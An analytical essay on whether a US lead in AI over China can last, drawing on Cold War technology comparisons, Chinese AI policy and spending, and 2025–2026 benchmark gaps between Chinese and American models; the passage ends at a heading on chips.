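In 2018, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that a lead in AI would be hard to sustain if commercial companies kept driving the research. He compared it with the American lead in stealth, a technology China had first put into service in a fighter only a year earlier. Stealth has only military uses, so few companies outside the arms industry have reason to learn it. AI is useful for shopping, farming and trading shares, so companies in many countries want to copy one another's advances, and their governments can then turn to them for help.

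Horowitz compares AI with the railway. Armies used railways to gather troops faster, but merchants wanted fast shipping too, so dense networks spread around the world and no country could easily keep an advantage. He thinks the space race, which two governments ran mainly for national purposes, may be a poor comparison. He prefers the late nineteenth-century competition in steel and chemicals among companies from many countries.

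Horowitz also wrote that the first country to develop military AI could stay ahead for longer if the most important software is specifically military, or if only the richest countries can afford the computing power to create it. Software that coordinates a whole battle, for example, may have no civilian counterpart, and military systems need extra protection against hacking and false signals. Even then, he thought AI might be easier to copy than stealth, which he called an "outlier". Stealth is famous partly because the lead lasted so long, so using it as the model for AI makes long leads look more common than they were.

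### What the commercial argument leaves out

Commercial technology doesn't always spread quickly, as the long Soviet lag in computers shows. But Japan, which could trade freely with the United States, caught up in chips, so the railway argument applies best to countries that take part in trade.

Westwick pointed out in 2021 that China has a flourishing high-tech industry, which the Soviet Union lacked. This is a good reason to expect China to copy AI faster than the Soviet Union copied computers, although American limits on advanced chip sales to China have partly restored the Cold War embargo.

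Westwick also argues that manufacturing skill was a major barrier to copying stealth aircraft and quiet submarines, and that AI depends less on precision manufacturing. The claim about AI is true of the software. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run it, whereas a Soviet engineer with complete plans for a quiet submarine still needed a factory that could cut the gears.

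Advanced AI chips require extremely precise manufacturing. In a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, AI policy writer Miles Brundage explains that American companies such as Nvidia produce most of these chips by working with TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). A rival might therefore copy one AI model easily and still struggle to build the next one. Soviet chipmakers could similarly reproduce an American chip but not the industry that kept improving it.

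### Two mistakes about Cold War leads

A long lead does not prove that a determined rival would have failed. The Soviet Union never fielded a stealth aircraft, but it probably started too late to finish one before it collapsed. China, which made a determined effort, did field one.

A long lead is evidence that a technology is hard to copy only if the rival tried to copy it. Suppose an analyst thinks a technology is equally likely to be hard or easy to copy, then learns that the leader stayed ahead for 20 years. If the rival never tried, the lead would have lasted 20 years either way, so the odds stay even. If the rival tried throughout, the analyst might put the chance of a 20-year lead at 50 per cent if the technology was hard to copy and 5 per cent if it was easy. The odds that it was hard to copy would then rise to ten to one.

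Aircraft carriers come closer to the evidence analysts need because, according to Horowitz, the Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. The hard parts were operating the ship, launching and recovering aircraft, and working with the rest of the fleet, so the case is better evidence that the organisation was hard to copy than that the technology was.

Moscow's lack of interest in some of the technologies where it lagged longest also does not show that AI is easy to copy. The Soviet navy was slow to take an interest in quiet submarines, and once it did, building them still took many years. Its early indifference was not evidence that they would be easy to build, and it is even weaker evidence about AI, a different technology.

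### How long an AI lead might last and what it would be worth

Most of the RAND essays are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a broad range of important tasks at least as well as people. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect major powers to reach important milestones at roughly the same time. They also expect the leader to be unsure of the size and duration of its lead, which would make it less tempted to exploit the lead aggressively. These are assumptions more than findings, though Vaynman and Volpe cite the progress of the Chinese company DeepSeek in support.

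Brundage also thinks other states will not be far behind, partly because AI companies are nowhere near ready to stop skilled government hackers from stealing their work. He expects those states to be limited mainly by compute, the chips and processing capacity they have for adapting and running AI. That could matter a great deal to China, which had around 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, compared with roughly 70 per cent for the United States, according to Foreign Affairs in January 2026.

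OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, February 2026) says that only a few countries produce the most capable models but many groups are "not far behind". It argues that a small lead is worth only a little if AI improves gradually with more computing power, but could be decisive if it improves in sudden jumps.

In one of their examples, AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster by 2030. The decade to 2040 would then bring a century of progress at the old rate, and a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary research. Submarines that navies are building now might become easy to find long before their planned retirement.

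Research is not the same as equipment in service, however. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. The lead that counts in war is therefore:

lead in service = lead in the laboratory + follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time

If the leader is one year ahead in the laboratory but takes five years to put the result into service, a follower that takes four years will field it at the same time. The Soviet Union made up for part of its lag in computing this way. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the American think tank CNAS, likewise argues that the first country to build AGI would not automatically dominate, because it would still have to turn AGI into wealth and power.

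The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a large lead in AI would give a country much power over a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. To overcome that protection, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all the rival's weapons or an almost perfect defence. Thousands of steps would have to work on the first attempt, with no realistic test beforehand, while the rival could add decoys or find other ways to deliver its bombs. Fearon accepts that AGI could still help a country seize less important territory or break into military computers.

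Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* notes that the leading powers could extend even a short lead over everyone else if AI becomes good at improving AI. Their head start would then matter more than the time a rival needs to copy any one model. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, argues that every month of lead matters for safety, because countries in a close race would feel forced to abandon caution. But a lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to use it up, and a country six months ahead can pause for at most six months before its rival draws level.

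### Four cases

Many of these disagreements depend on whether AI breakthroughs are easy to copy and whether China is determined to match the most advanced models. Sullivan and Feldman (2026) build a policy guide around those two questions in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Foreign Affairs on 27 January 2026. Jake Sullivan was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman had built AI systems for the US government. They also ask whether AI will reach superintelligence, far beyond human ability, or level off for a time, which mostly affects how much is at stake.

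Invented numbers show how the two questions combine. Suppose a breakthrough takes China five years to copy if it is hard and six months if it is easy, and that China begins either at once or five years later. The American lead would then be:

| | China starts at once | China starts five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to copy | 5 years | 10 years |
| Easy to copy | 6 months | 5 years 6 months |

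A hard-to-copy technology that China pursued at once would give the United States almost the same lead as an easy one that China ignored for five years. Four years after either breakthrough, only the United States would have the technology. But China could match the easy one within six months of deciding to, so American officials who mistook it for a hard one could badly misjudge how safe they were.

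If AI is hard to copy and China is trying, the lead should last about as long as China needs to catch up, probably years. Export controls are most useful in this case because they slow work that is already under way. If superintelligence is within reach, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten them as far as officials can enforce them. Secrecy and strong protection against theft also matter a great deal, since stolen weights or methods could save China years. Racing makes more sense than in the other cases because the winner would have time to use its advantage. It is also dangerous because, as Pruet and colleagues reason, a country facing sudden, decisive gains by its rival has a stronger motive to attack first. Both sides might therefore want to negotiate limits, but each could gain a great deal by cheating.

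The United States would keep its lead longest in a technology that is hard to copy and that China does not pursue. It would then have little reason to race and could slow down for safety without a treaty, though talks could still reduce mistrust. Export controls would mostly be insurance in case China changed its mind, which Sullivan and Feldman think could happen "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. The controls would still protect model weights and key staff, and stop China from buying the intellectual property of AI companies that fail. Secrecy could be narrower. Westwick endorses the advice of a 1982 National Academy of Sciences report to build "high walls around narrow areas". He estimates that security added perhaps 15 per cent to the cost of the B-2 bomber, and notes that it also kept designers and factory workers apart.

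If AI is easy to copy and China is trying to copy it, the lead may last only months. Export controls on chips would then achieve almost nothing if China can make good enough chips of its own, but they could still slow it somewhat if it is catching up through theft or distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Secrecy would not protect the lead for long, and Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI may shorten the life of secrets further by working out technical ideas without any spying. Preventing theft would still help keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. Racing would bring only a short advantage, but Sullivan and Feldman would still keep up with the frontier for defensive reasons, while strengthening computer networks and protection against biological attack. They also think the shared danger could make an agreement more attractive to both the United States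 and China, even if it remained hard to enforce.

If AI is easy to copy but China is not trying, the lead could last for years and then disappear quickly. Export controls would have little Chinese effort to slow, and secrecy would protect the lead only until China made a serious effort. Theft could still be a serious problem, because a country that isn't racing may be waiting to copy the winner. Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and prioritize espionage. If so, by racing, the United States would be funding breakthroughs that China could soon use, which strengthens the case for holding back, although China might be racing in secret. Negotiated limits might require little sacrifice from Beijing at this stage, but it would also have little reason to give up an option it could easily use later.

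How hard it is to catch up and whether a rival tries to do so also affect each other. Sullivan and Feldman note that American policy can make catching up harder, and that China's decision to race depends partly on how hard it expects catching up to be. Tighter export controls might persuade Beijing that the race is too expensive, or they might convince it that it can't rely on foreign chips and must spend more on developing its own.

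### Whether each side could check the other

Negotiated limits would require each country to detect cheating by the other. Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic because civilian and military AI look alike. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's other weapons, but inspectors who examined an advanced AI model might learn military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose a more modest agreement among leading states and companies to mark military AI so that others could tell it apart from civilian systems.

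Brundage is more hopeful because training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of chips, and the factories and data centres involved are hard to hide. Since each chip can do only so many calculations per second, inspectors who knew how many chips a country had could compare the chips' total capacity with the uses the country declared, then ask about any capacity left unexplained. Vaynman and Volpe, by contrast, say AI lacks the choke points that other technologies have. The disagreement also matters for export controls, which depend on the same concentrated supply of chips.

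If Brundage is right, limits on AI will be easiest to verify while it needs enormous amounts of compute, which is also when it is hardest to copy. If better methods let small groups build dangerous models with few chips, countries may want an agreement more but find it harder to enforce.

Ferguson (2026) saw little sign in June of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. By August, CNAS thought the prospects for talks had improved, because the two countries' leaders had discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussion.

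## 2017 to 2026: whether China is trying to match the most advanced AI

American arguments about AI often assume that China is racing to match or pass the best American models. Sullivan and Feldman treat this as an open question and add that Chinese institutions may not all act alike.

Chinese policy combines three aims: spreading AI through the economy, making advanced chips without foreign help, and matching or passing the best American models. A country can pursue any of these without the others. A factory can benefit from a model that is a year behind the best, and a company can train an excellent model on foreign chips. Unless China is trying to match frontier models, the most capable ones, an American lead in them is not evidence that they are hard to copy, and Chinese enthusiasm for AI in factories does not show that China is trying to match them.

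### What the plans promise

The Chinese government had a three-year plan for AI in May 2016, translated in *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a longer-term plan, translated in DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017). Its goals were for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and be the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030.

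The 2017 plan said that China was behind. It listed, among other gaps, a lack of major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and said the country had far too few leading researchers. Matching and then passing other countries was therefore an official aim from the start.

But the plan's numerical targets were for the size of the industry, not the quality of its technology. The plan called for the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion (roughly $145 billion) in 2030. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, said that the core industries of the "smart economy" were already worth at least 1 trillion yuan (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). If he was counting the same industries, China reached its 2030 target four years early, even though its best models were still about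 half a year behind the frontier.

The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets more precise deadlines, but only for the use of AI. According to CSET's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), the State Council wants adoption of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes this as integrating AI across 90 per cent of the economy, which overstates the target, since an AI-powered phone or a smart home appliance would count as a smart device. The policy also calls for better models and breakthroughs in AI chips, but sets no dates or measures for either.

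A later manufacturing policy also focuses on using AI. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* includes a target of choosing 1,000 companies as benchmarks for others.

China's current five-year plan, adopted in March 2026, runs to 2030. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who contributed to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the previous plan. Only one phrase, about exploring paths towards general AI, comes close to naming AGI as a goal. The government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for one year, did not mention AGI.

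The five-year plan uses stronger language for chips. It promises "extraordinary measures" to advance technology, as MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports, and integrated circuits come first on the list of technologies that need them. But Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told DigiChina that the plan emphasizes building up everything around the chips, including software, data and computing centres, more than any single target for chip performance or output.

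### Which aim has the money

The central government's most identifiable financial support has gone to chips. The finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20 per cent cheaper than their actual price when officials compare bids. A Chinese server priced at 120,000 yuan would then count as costing 96,000 and beat a foreign one priced at 100,000. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, told DigiChina that energy subsidies had reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres using Chinese AI chips. Provinces and cities also offer incentives.

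Banks are lending more as well. In March 2026 some large Chinese banks were aiming to increase loans to innovative companies by around 30 per cent. Lending to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, but that figure covers every kind of technology, and the firms have to repay the loans. Support for chips comes through so many channels that the total is difficult to estimate.

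| Aim | Deadline in national policy | Backing |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading AI through the economy | Over 70% adoption of smart devices and agents by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | Government purchases of computing services, test centres, promised fiscal support with no sum attached |
| Independence in chips | No single dated target | Preference in government purchasing, cheaper electricity, bank lending |
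| Matching or passing the best models | "World-leading" AI by 2030, without a definition | Local research programmes and subsidies, and the companies' own money |

China's central government has set its clearest deadlines for AI adoption and given its clearest financial support to chips. It has done less of either for matching the best models, although better chips would help with that too.

The state's support for domestic chips can work against its support for better models. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, adapted its models to Chinese chips because, according to Sun, large public contracts had in effect come to require compatibility with domestic hardware. A government that cared only about having the best model soon would let developers use whichever chips worked best.

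### What Xi has told different audiences

Xi has described AI as a competition when speaking to the Communist Party's Politburo. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, an analysis from the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, quotes his remarks from two meetings. In October 2018 he called AI a strategic lever for seizing the initiative in global scientific and technological competition. In April 2025 he urged his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage".

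Xi was more conciliatory at an international AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He said that AI should always remain under human control and that its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He offered developing countries 5,000 training places and promised to help 30 countries use a Chinese weather warning system. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, saw his appearance as a sign that Beijing was making AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy.

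The Politburo remarks are better evidence of Chinese priorities than what Xi said in Shanghai, where he was trying to win over foreign governments. But they don't show which kind of advantage he had in mind. China could gain one through better factories and cheaper robots as well as through better models.

### What the companies want

Triolo and Goodrich (2018) observed in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set its targets.

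Some company leaders also have goals that go beyond the government's plans. Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, has said he hopes to create AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI "a certainty" and said the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Wu's prediction also suits his business, because Alibaba sells cloud computing and makes AI chips, and superintelligence would presumably need a lot of both.

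Chinese companies' models are better evidence of their aims than their slogans are. DeepSeek's R1, released in early 2025, was the first Chinese model that many observers considered close to the frontier, and the company let anyone download it. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was first on VandeHei's September 2026 list of four Chinese models that Americans needed to know. Alibaba has said it wants its Qwen models to become the "Android for the AI era", meaning the standard system on which other companies build their products.

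Alibaba's comparison with Android suggests that it wants users as well as technical leadership. In September 2026, Chinese companies supplied five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI developers. Sun argues that giving models away also makes commercial sense for companies short of chips, because they can then compete on efficiency. Chorzempa noted that nothing in the five-year plan stops Alibaba or others from keeping their models closed.

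Even so, a company that cared only about adoption could save money by training less capable models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have kept trying to build very good ones, which suggests that they want to stay close to the frontier even if they do not expect to lead it soon.

The state influences these companies. Segal writes that the Communist Party sets the long-term strategy and directs private companies' efforts towards it, although the interests of companies and officials do not always overlap. Sun describes a lighter form of control, in which the government makes it profitable for companies to do what it wants but does not tell them which models to build or which chips to use.

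### Racing for AGI or spreading applications

The Jamestown Foundation makes the fullest case that the Chinese state is racing for AGI. It argues that the government can pursue both AGI and applications, because applications earn money and political support while breakthroughs give China control of the technology. Its best evidence comes from local governments. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI. In May 2023 the city adopted measures to pool computing power, fund research on large models and explore new paths to AGI. Shanghai started its own programme in April 2025.

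Other parts of the argument are weaker. Jamestown cites competitions held in Inner Mongolia and Anhui in 2023, but both had "innovation application" in their names, and Anhui's winners could get subsidies for setting up projects there. The competitions sound more like efforts to attract business than steps towards AGI. Jamestown also treats the AI Plus policy as effectively making "applied AGI" a national benchmark, but China could meet the policy's adoption targets with phones, cars and software that fall far short of AGI.

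The dispute is partly about translation, because the Chinese phrase in the five-year plan can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", which need not approach human ability. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A participant in the forum thread *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* replied that the phrase had appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and usually meant something more modest. Another thought its inclusion still mattered because five-year plans affect which provincial leaders win promotion. Under either translation, a few words in a plan of about 140 pages do not suggest a crash programme.

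The writer Johanna Costigan told DigiChina that Chinese officials had steered companies towards present-day AI, while discussion in the United States followed the predictions of laboratories that expect AGI soon. In her view, Beijing considers AGI worth researching but is not staking the country's future on it. VandeHei likewise describes Chinese leaders as preoccupied with adoption and state control, while the United States tries to build superior AI faster.

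Chorzempa thinks this contrast can be overstated. The American government's AI plan calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance, while China's plan refers to winning the strategic initiative in fierce international competition. Both plans aim to speed up AI development as well as its use.

China's emphasis on applications may also reflect what it can't do. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese AI both to government policy and to constraints on the industry. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told DigiChina that making advanced chips had become an engineering problem, and that the state could do little more to speed up progress. It could do more to reduce waste, for example by moving organisations from scattered data centres to shared cloud services. A state think tank puts China's rate of cloud use at about 28 per cent, compared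 with roughly 60 per cent in the United States.

Chinese developers appear to prefer cheap, efficient models, but it is hard to tell how much this is a choice and how much it reflects limited access to advanced chips. If they could buy as many of these chips as they liked, they might compete much harder at the frontier, and the preference might weaken. Soviet tanks raised the same difficulty, since their simple designs suited both Soviet doctrine and Soviet factories.

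The evidence fits a race among companies better than one led by the state. China's leading developers are trying to stay near the frontier, and some say they want to go beyond it. The central government supports them, but its most specific commitments are to adoption and chips.

### Comparing the spending

Comparing Chinese and American state support for AI is misleading because it leaves out almost all of the American effort, which is privately funded. Segal reports that the US government invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times as much. Comparing Chinese bank loans with American private investment is just as misleading, because most of the loans have nothing to do with AI.

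Comparing computing capacity is fairer than comparing spending, because capacity is what the spending has bought. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI chip cluster performance and China had 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. The estimate in *Foreign Affairs* from January 2026 implies a ratio of about seven to one. American restrictions on chip sales account for part of the gap, so the gap overstates any difference in how much the two countries want to compete.

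The gap in models was smaller, with the United States producing 40 notable models in 2024 and China 15. Notable models are not necessarily among the most advanced, but the count makes it hard to argue that China left model-building to the Americans.

China is better placed in electricity, which VandeHei calls the biggest bottleneck in the American expansion. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expects China to add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over five years. China built much of its power supply for other purposes, so this is weak evidence that it is racing to the frontier, but cheap power could support such a race.

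### When China started and what it committed

China's start delay depends on what counts as the beginning of a serious effort, but most of the possible dates are early:

| Possible start | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Before 2017 | Large private investment and a national three-year plan |
| 2020 | Institute for general AI in Beijing |
| May 2023 | Beijing's measures on computing power and large models |
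| April 2025 | Xi's call to win the advantage in AI |
| March 2026 | General AI in the five-year plan |

Beijing's city government had measures on large models in place about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Soviet navy, by comparison, probably waited around ten years before it began serious work on quieting its submarines. The Chinese delay could be considered longer if only explicit national policy on AGI counts, but DeepSeek had already released R1 by the time such a policy appeared. A choice not to start therefore cannot explain much of the remaining American lead.

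The resources China has committed are less conclusive evidence. Private investment is substantial, and the state is helping to provide chips, power and loans. But unlike the Soviet atomic bomb project under Stalin, frontier models do not get first claim on every resource. Scarce chips are also needed for AI adoption across the economy, and developers must sometimes accept domestic hardware for political reasons. China is making a serious effort, but it could probably make a larger one.

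### How China differs from the Soviet Union of the 1970s

The Soviet Union wanted to catch up in computing, as China does in AI, so ambition is not the main difference between them. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said in September 2026 that China was determined not to repeat its mistake of missing the industrial revolution, according to *What the West misses when it judges China’s dogged AI pursuit* (2026). Stalin made much the same argument in 1931.

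A more important difference, which Balakrishnan also raised, is that the United States and China rely on shared technology, whereas the Americans and Soviets worked in isolated systems. Soviet engineers had little access to the IBM machines they were copying. Chinese developers have long used the same tools and research as their American rivals, and each side can study the other's published models. Export controls have cut China off from some of the hardware but not from the rest of this shared technology.

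China also has companies that compete for customers. Soviet designers built computers on government orders, for factories and offices that often saw little use for them. Chinese developers invested before the government told them to and now have users at home and abroad. The adoption targets should increase demand further, and the revenue could help pay for better models even if officials care mainly about applications.

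Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, told DigiChina that state universities and institutes account for a much larger share of scientific progress in China than in the United States, and that Chinese companies have trouble turning that progress into products. The Soviet Union had a similar problem. China's five-year plan is meant to address this by giving companies more say in state research projects and how the projects' money is spent. The problem may matter less in AI, where companies already build the leading models.

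Chinese leaders share the Soviet fear of losing control of information. In September 2026 China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could threaten political and ideological security. Soviet officials with the same worry were reluctant to let computers spread, but Beijing wants AI almost everywhere, in forms it can monitor and steer.

China's armed forces also have a clear use for AI. According to Janes, a defence publisher, the five-year plan prioritises moving the military towards "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and autonomous systems. The Soviet navy of the 1960s, by contrast, preferred fast submarines to quiet ones. Military demand makes it very unlikely that China is indifferent to AI, but it does not require the best general model, since a drone may need a small program that runs quickly on a cheap chip.

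American policy may be making China more determined. *Xi Jinping has made China's hard-tech rise core to his policy* (Liu, 2026) argues that attempts to contain China have strengthened its technology plans and helped turn it from a fast follower into a country at the frontier. The timing is consistent with this for chips, because the new five-year plan, the first since the United States imposed its main controls, puts much more weight on self-reliance. The argument is less convincing for AI as a whole, because Beijing set its 2030 goal five years before those controls began.

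## 2022 to 2026: how hard AI has been to copy for rivals who try

Chinese developers have been trying hard to build leading AI models since at least 2023. The gap between their models and American ones is therefore better evidence of how hard copying is than most Cold War leads, which often included a long delay before the rival started. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were several months behind, and the best Chinese AI chips about four years.

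### How far behind the models are

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are the easiest Chinese models for outsiders to test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them with closed models, which customers can use but not download. For each open model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on a common index.

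The best open model in December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. When Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, it was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which the American company Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. Moonshot's customers had been able to use Kimi online since 23 October (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), which was 52 days after Fable 5.1's release.

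Tests of particular skills show longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from an American research group, covers cyber ability, or skill at finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems. In October 2026 the best open model on that measure, GLM-5.3 from Zhipu (now Z.ai), matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own cyber tests on two slightly older Chinese models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

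| Source | Models compared | Ability | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed | General | 4 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Open and closed | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open and closed | Visual and spatial reasoning | 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed | Cyber | 6–7 |
| AISI, 2026 | Open and closed | Cyber | 4–7 |
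| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American | General | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |

### Why the figures can mislead

Raschka's method rounds down an open model's lag behind closed models. Suppose the best closed score jumps from 80 to 100 in May, and an open model scores 85 in July. The method counts the open model as two months behind, although its score is much closer to the older closed model's than to the new one's. Something like this may have happened with Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in July 2024. Raschka puts it 71 days behind, which dates back to May, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. But according to scores from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips, no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek's V3 in December, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

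The figures also leave out models that companies have built but not released. If Anthropic had Fable 5.1 working two months before selling it, Kimi was about four months behind when it was released, not two. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, so the correction could be smaller.

Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, for example by training on similar questions. To check for this, *How far behind are open models?* compared results on nine tests with public questions and eight with private ones. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. With so few tests, some of the difference may come from the subjects they covered. But if tuning explains most of it, public tests understate the gap by about four months.

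Open-weight models are also an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones. Some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, and some open models are American. One of these, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December 2026. Amazon faces no export controls, so they can't have caused its lag. The lag more likely reflects how much effort American companies put into models they give away.

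Epoch AI's seven-month average lag for all Chinese models is the better figure for comparing countries, though it goes back to 2023 and so includes the period when Chinese developers were furthest behind.

### Five ways to catch up

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with much less compute can stay close to the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined.

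A follower can make its own discoveries, or rediscover what the leader has kept secret. A shortage of chips gives its researchers a reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute, and DeepSeek has invented several efficient methods. But testing ideas takes compute too, and AI companies spend more on experiments than on training their finished models. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for differences in prices. Doing its own research is the only way a follower could overtake the leader, but Epoch AI sees no reason to expect followers to make discoveries faster than leaders.

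Developers have got quicker results by working from published research and from what rivals have shown to be possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The best test so far is OpenAI's o1, the first model to reason, or work through a problem in steps, before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about how it had built o1, but the release showed rivals that the idea worked. DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after o1, by Raschka's count, and Epoch AI's rough estimates imply that it took about a tenth of the compute to train. DeepSeek may have started working on reasoning before o1 appeared, in which case it took longer than 130 days, but probably still far less than the three or four years that Soviet engineers needed to copy the B-29.

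However, rivals that know a method still need trial and error. MiniMax and Zhipu, for example, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Even a follower that fully understood a new model on its release day would have to train its own version, which might take three months.

Companies that hire a rival's researchers gain knowledge that papers leave out. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller rivals such as the French company Mistral. But researchers also move to the companies with the most compute, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, so these moves probably help American companies at least as much as Chinese ones.

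Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, seems to help followers most. DeepSeek's engineers trained a much smaller model on R1's answers, and it scored 92.8 per cent on a mathematics test, against R1's 97.3 per cent. On a science test it scored 49.1 per cent, against R1's 71.5 per cent, which suggests that narrow skills transfer better than broad knowledge. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold. If it cut the requirement by two-thirds, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could do about as well as one with a third could without distillation.

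Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, which means training their own models on Claude's output. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, whereas 4 billion were enough to distil R1. American companies want Washington to regulate distillation, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026). They could also protect their best models by not selling access, but they would lose revenue. Distillation alone is usually not enough to teach a model to reason across many kinds of task, because the model has to learn this partly through its own trial and error.

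Stolen weights would immediately give a rival the whole model without the need to train it. The advantage might not last long, because the rival would not get the data, software or people that produced the model. A thief who took Fable 5.1 on its release day, at the beginning of September 2026, would have been behind again within 11 weeks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that the group had tested the model's successor, Fable 5.2, by 17 November.

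### What it costs to arrive later

Running a model of a given ability gets cheaper very quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. If reaching the score costs C₀ when the leader first does it, then t years later it costs:

C(t) = C₀ ÷ 13^t

Suppose a company wants to run a large batch of work that costs $1 million on the first day any model can do it:

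| When the company runs the work | Cost |
|---|---|
| First day | $1,000,000 |
| 3 months later | $527,000 |
| 7 months later | $224,000 |
| 1 year later | $77,000 |

A rival that matches the leader three months later therefore pays about half as much to do the same work, and one that matches it a year later pays about a thirteenth. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that these are the costs of running models, not training them. A rival still has to pay for its own research and training, and the 13-fold figure does not measure how quickly those get cheaper.

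The rate of decline also varies a lot around the average. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) includes an example in which the cost of answering a science question at a set level of accuracy fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 45-fold at the average rate.

Falling costs help a country that is short of chips. With a thirteenth of the leader's computing capacity, it could do the leader's work of this year on the same scale about a year later. That assumes the savings all come from better software and smaller models, but some come from better chips, which China has the most trouble getting. The leader's costs fall too, so by then the leader could be running much better models.

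### Why chips are harder

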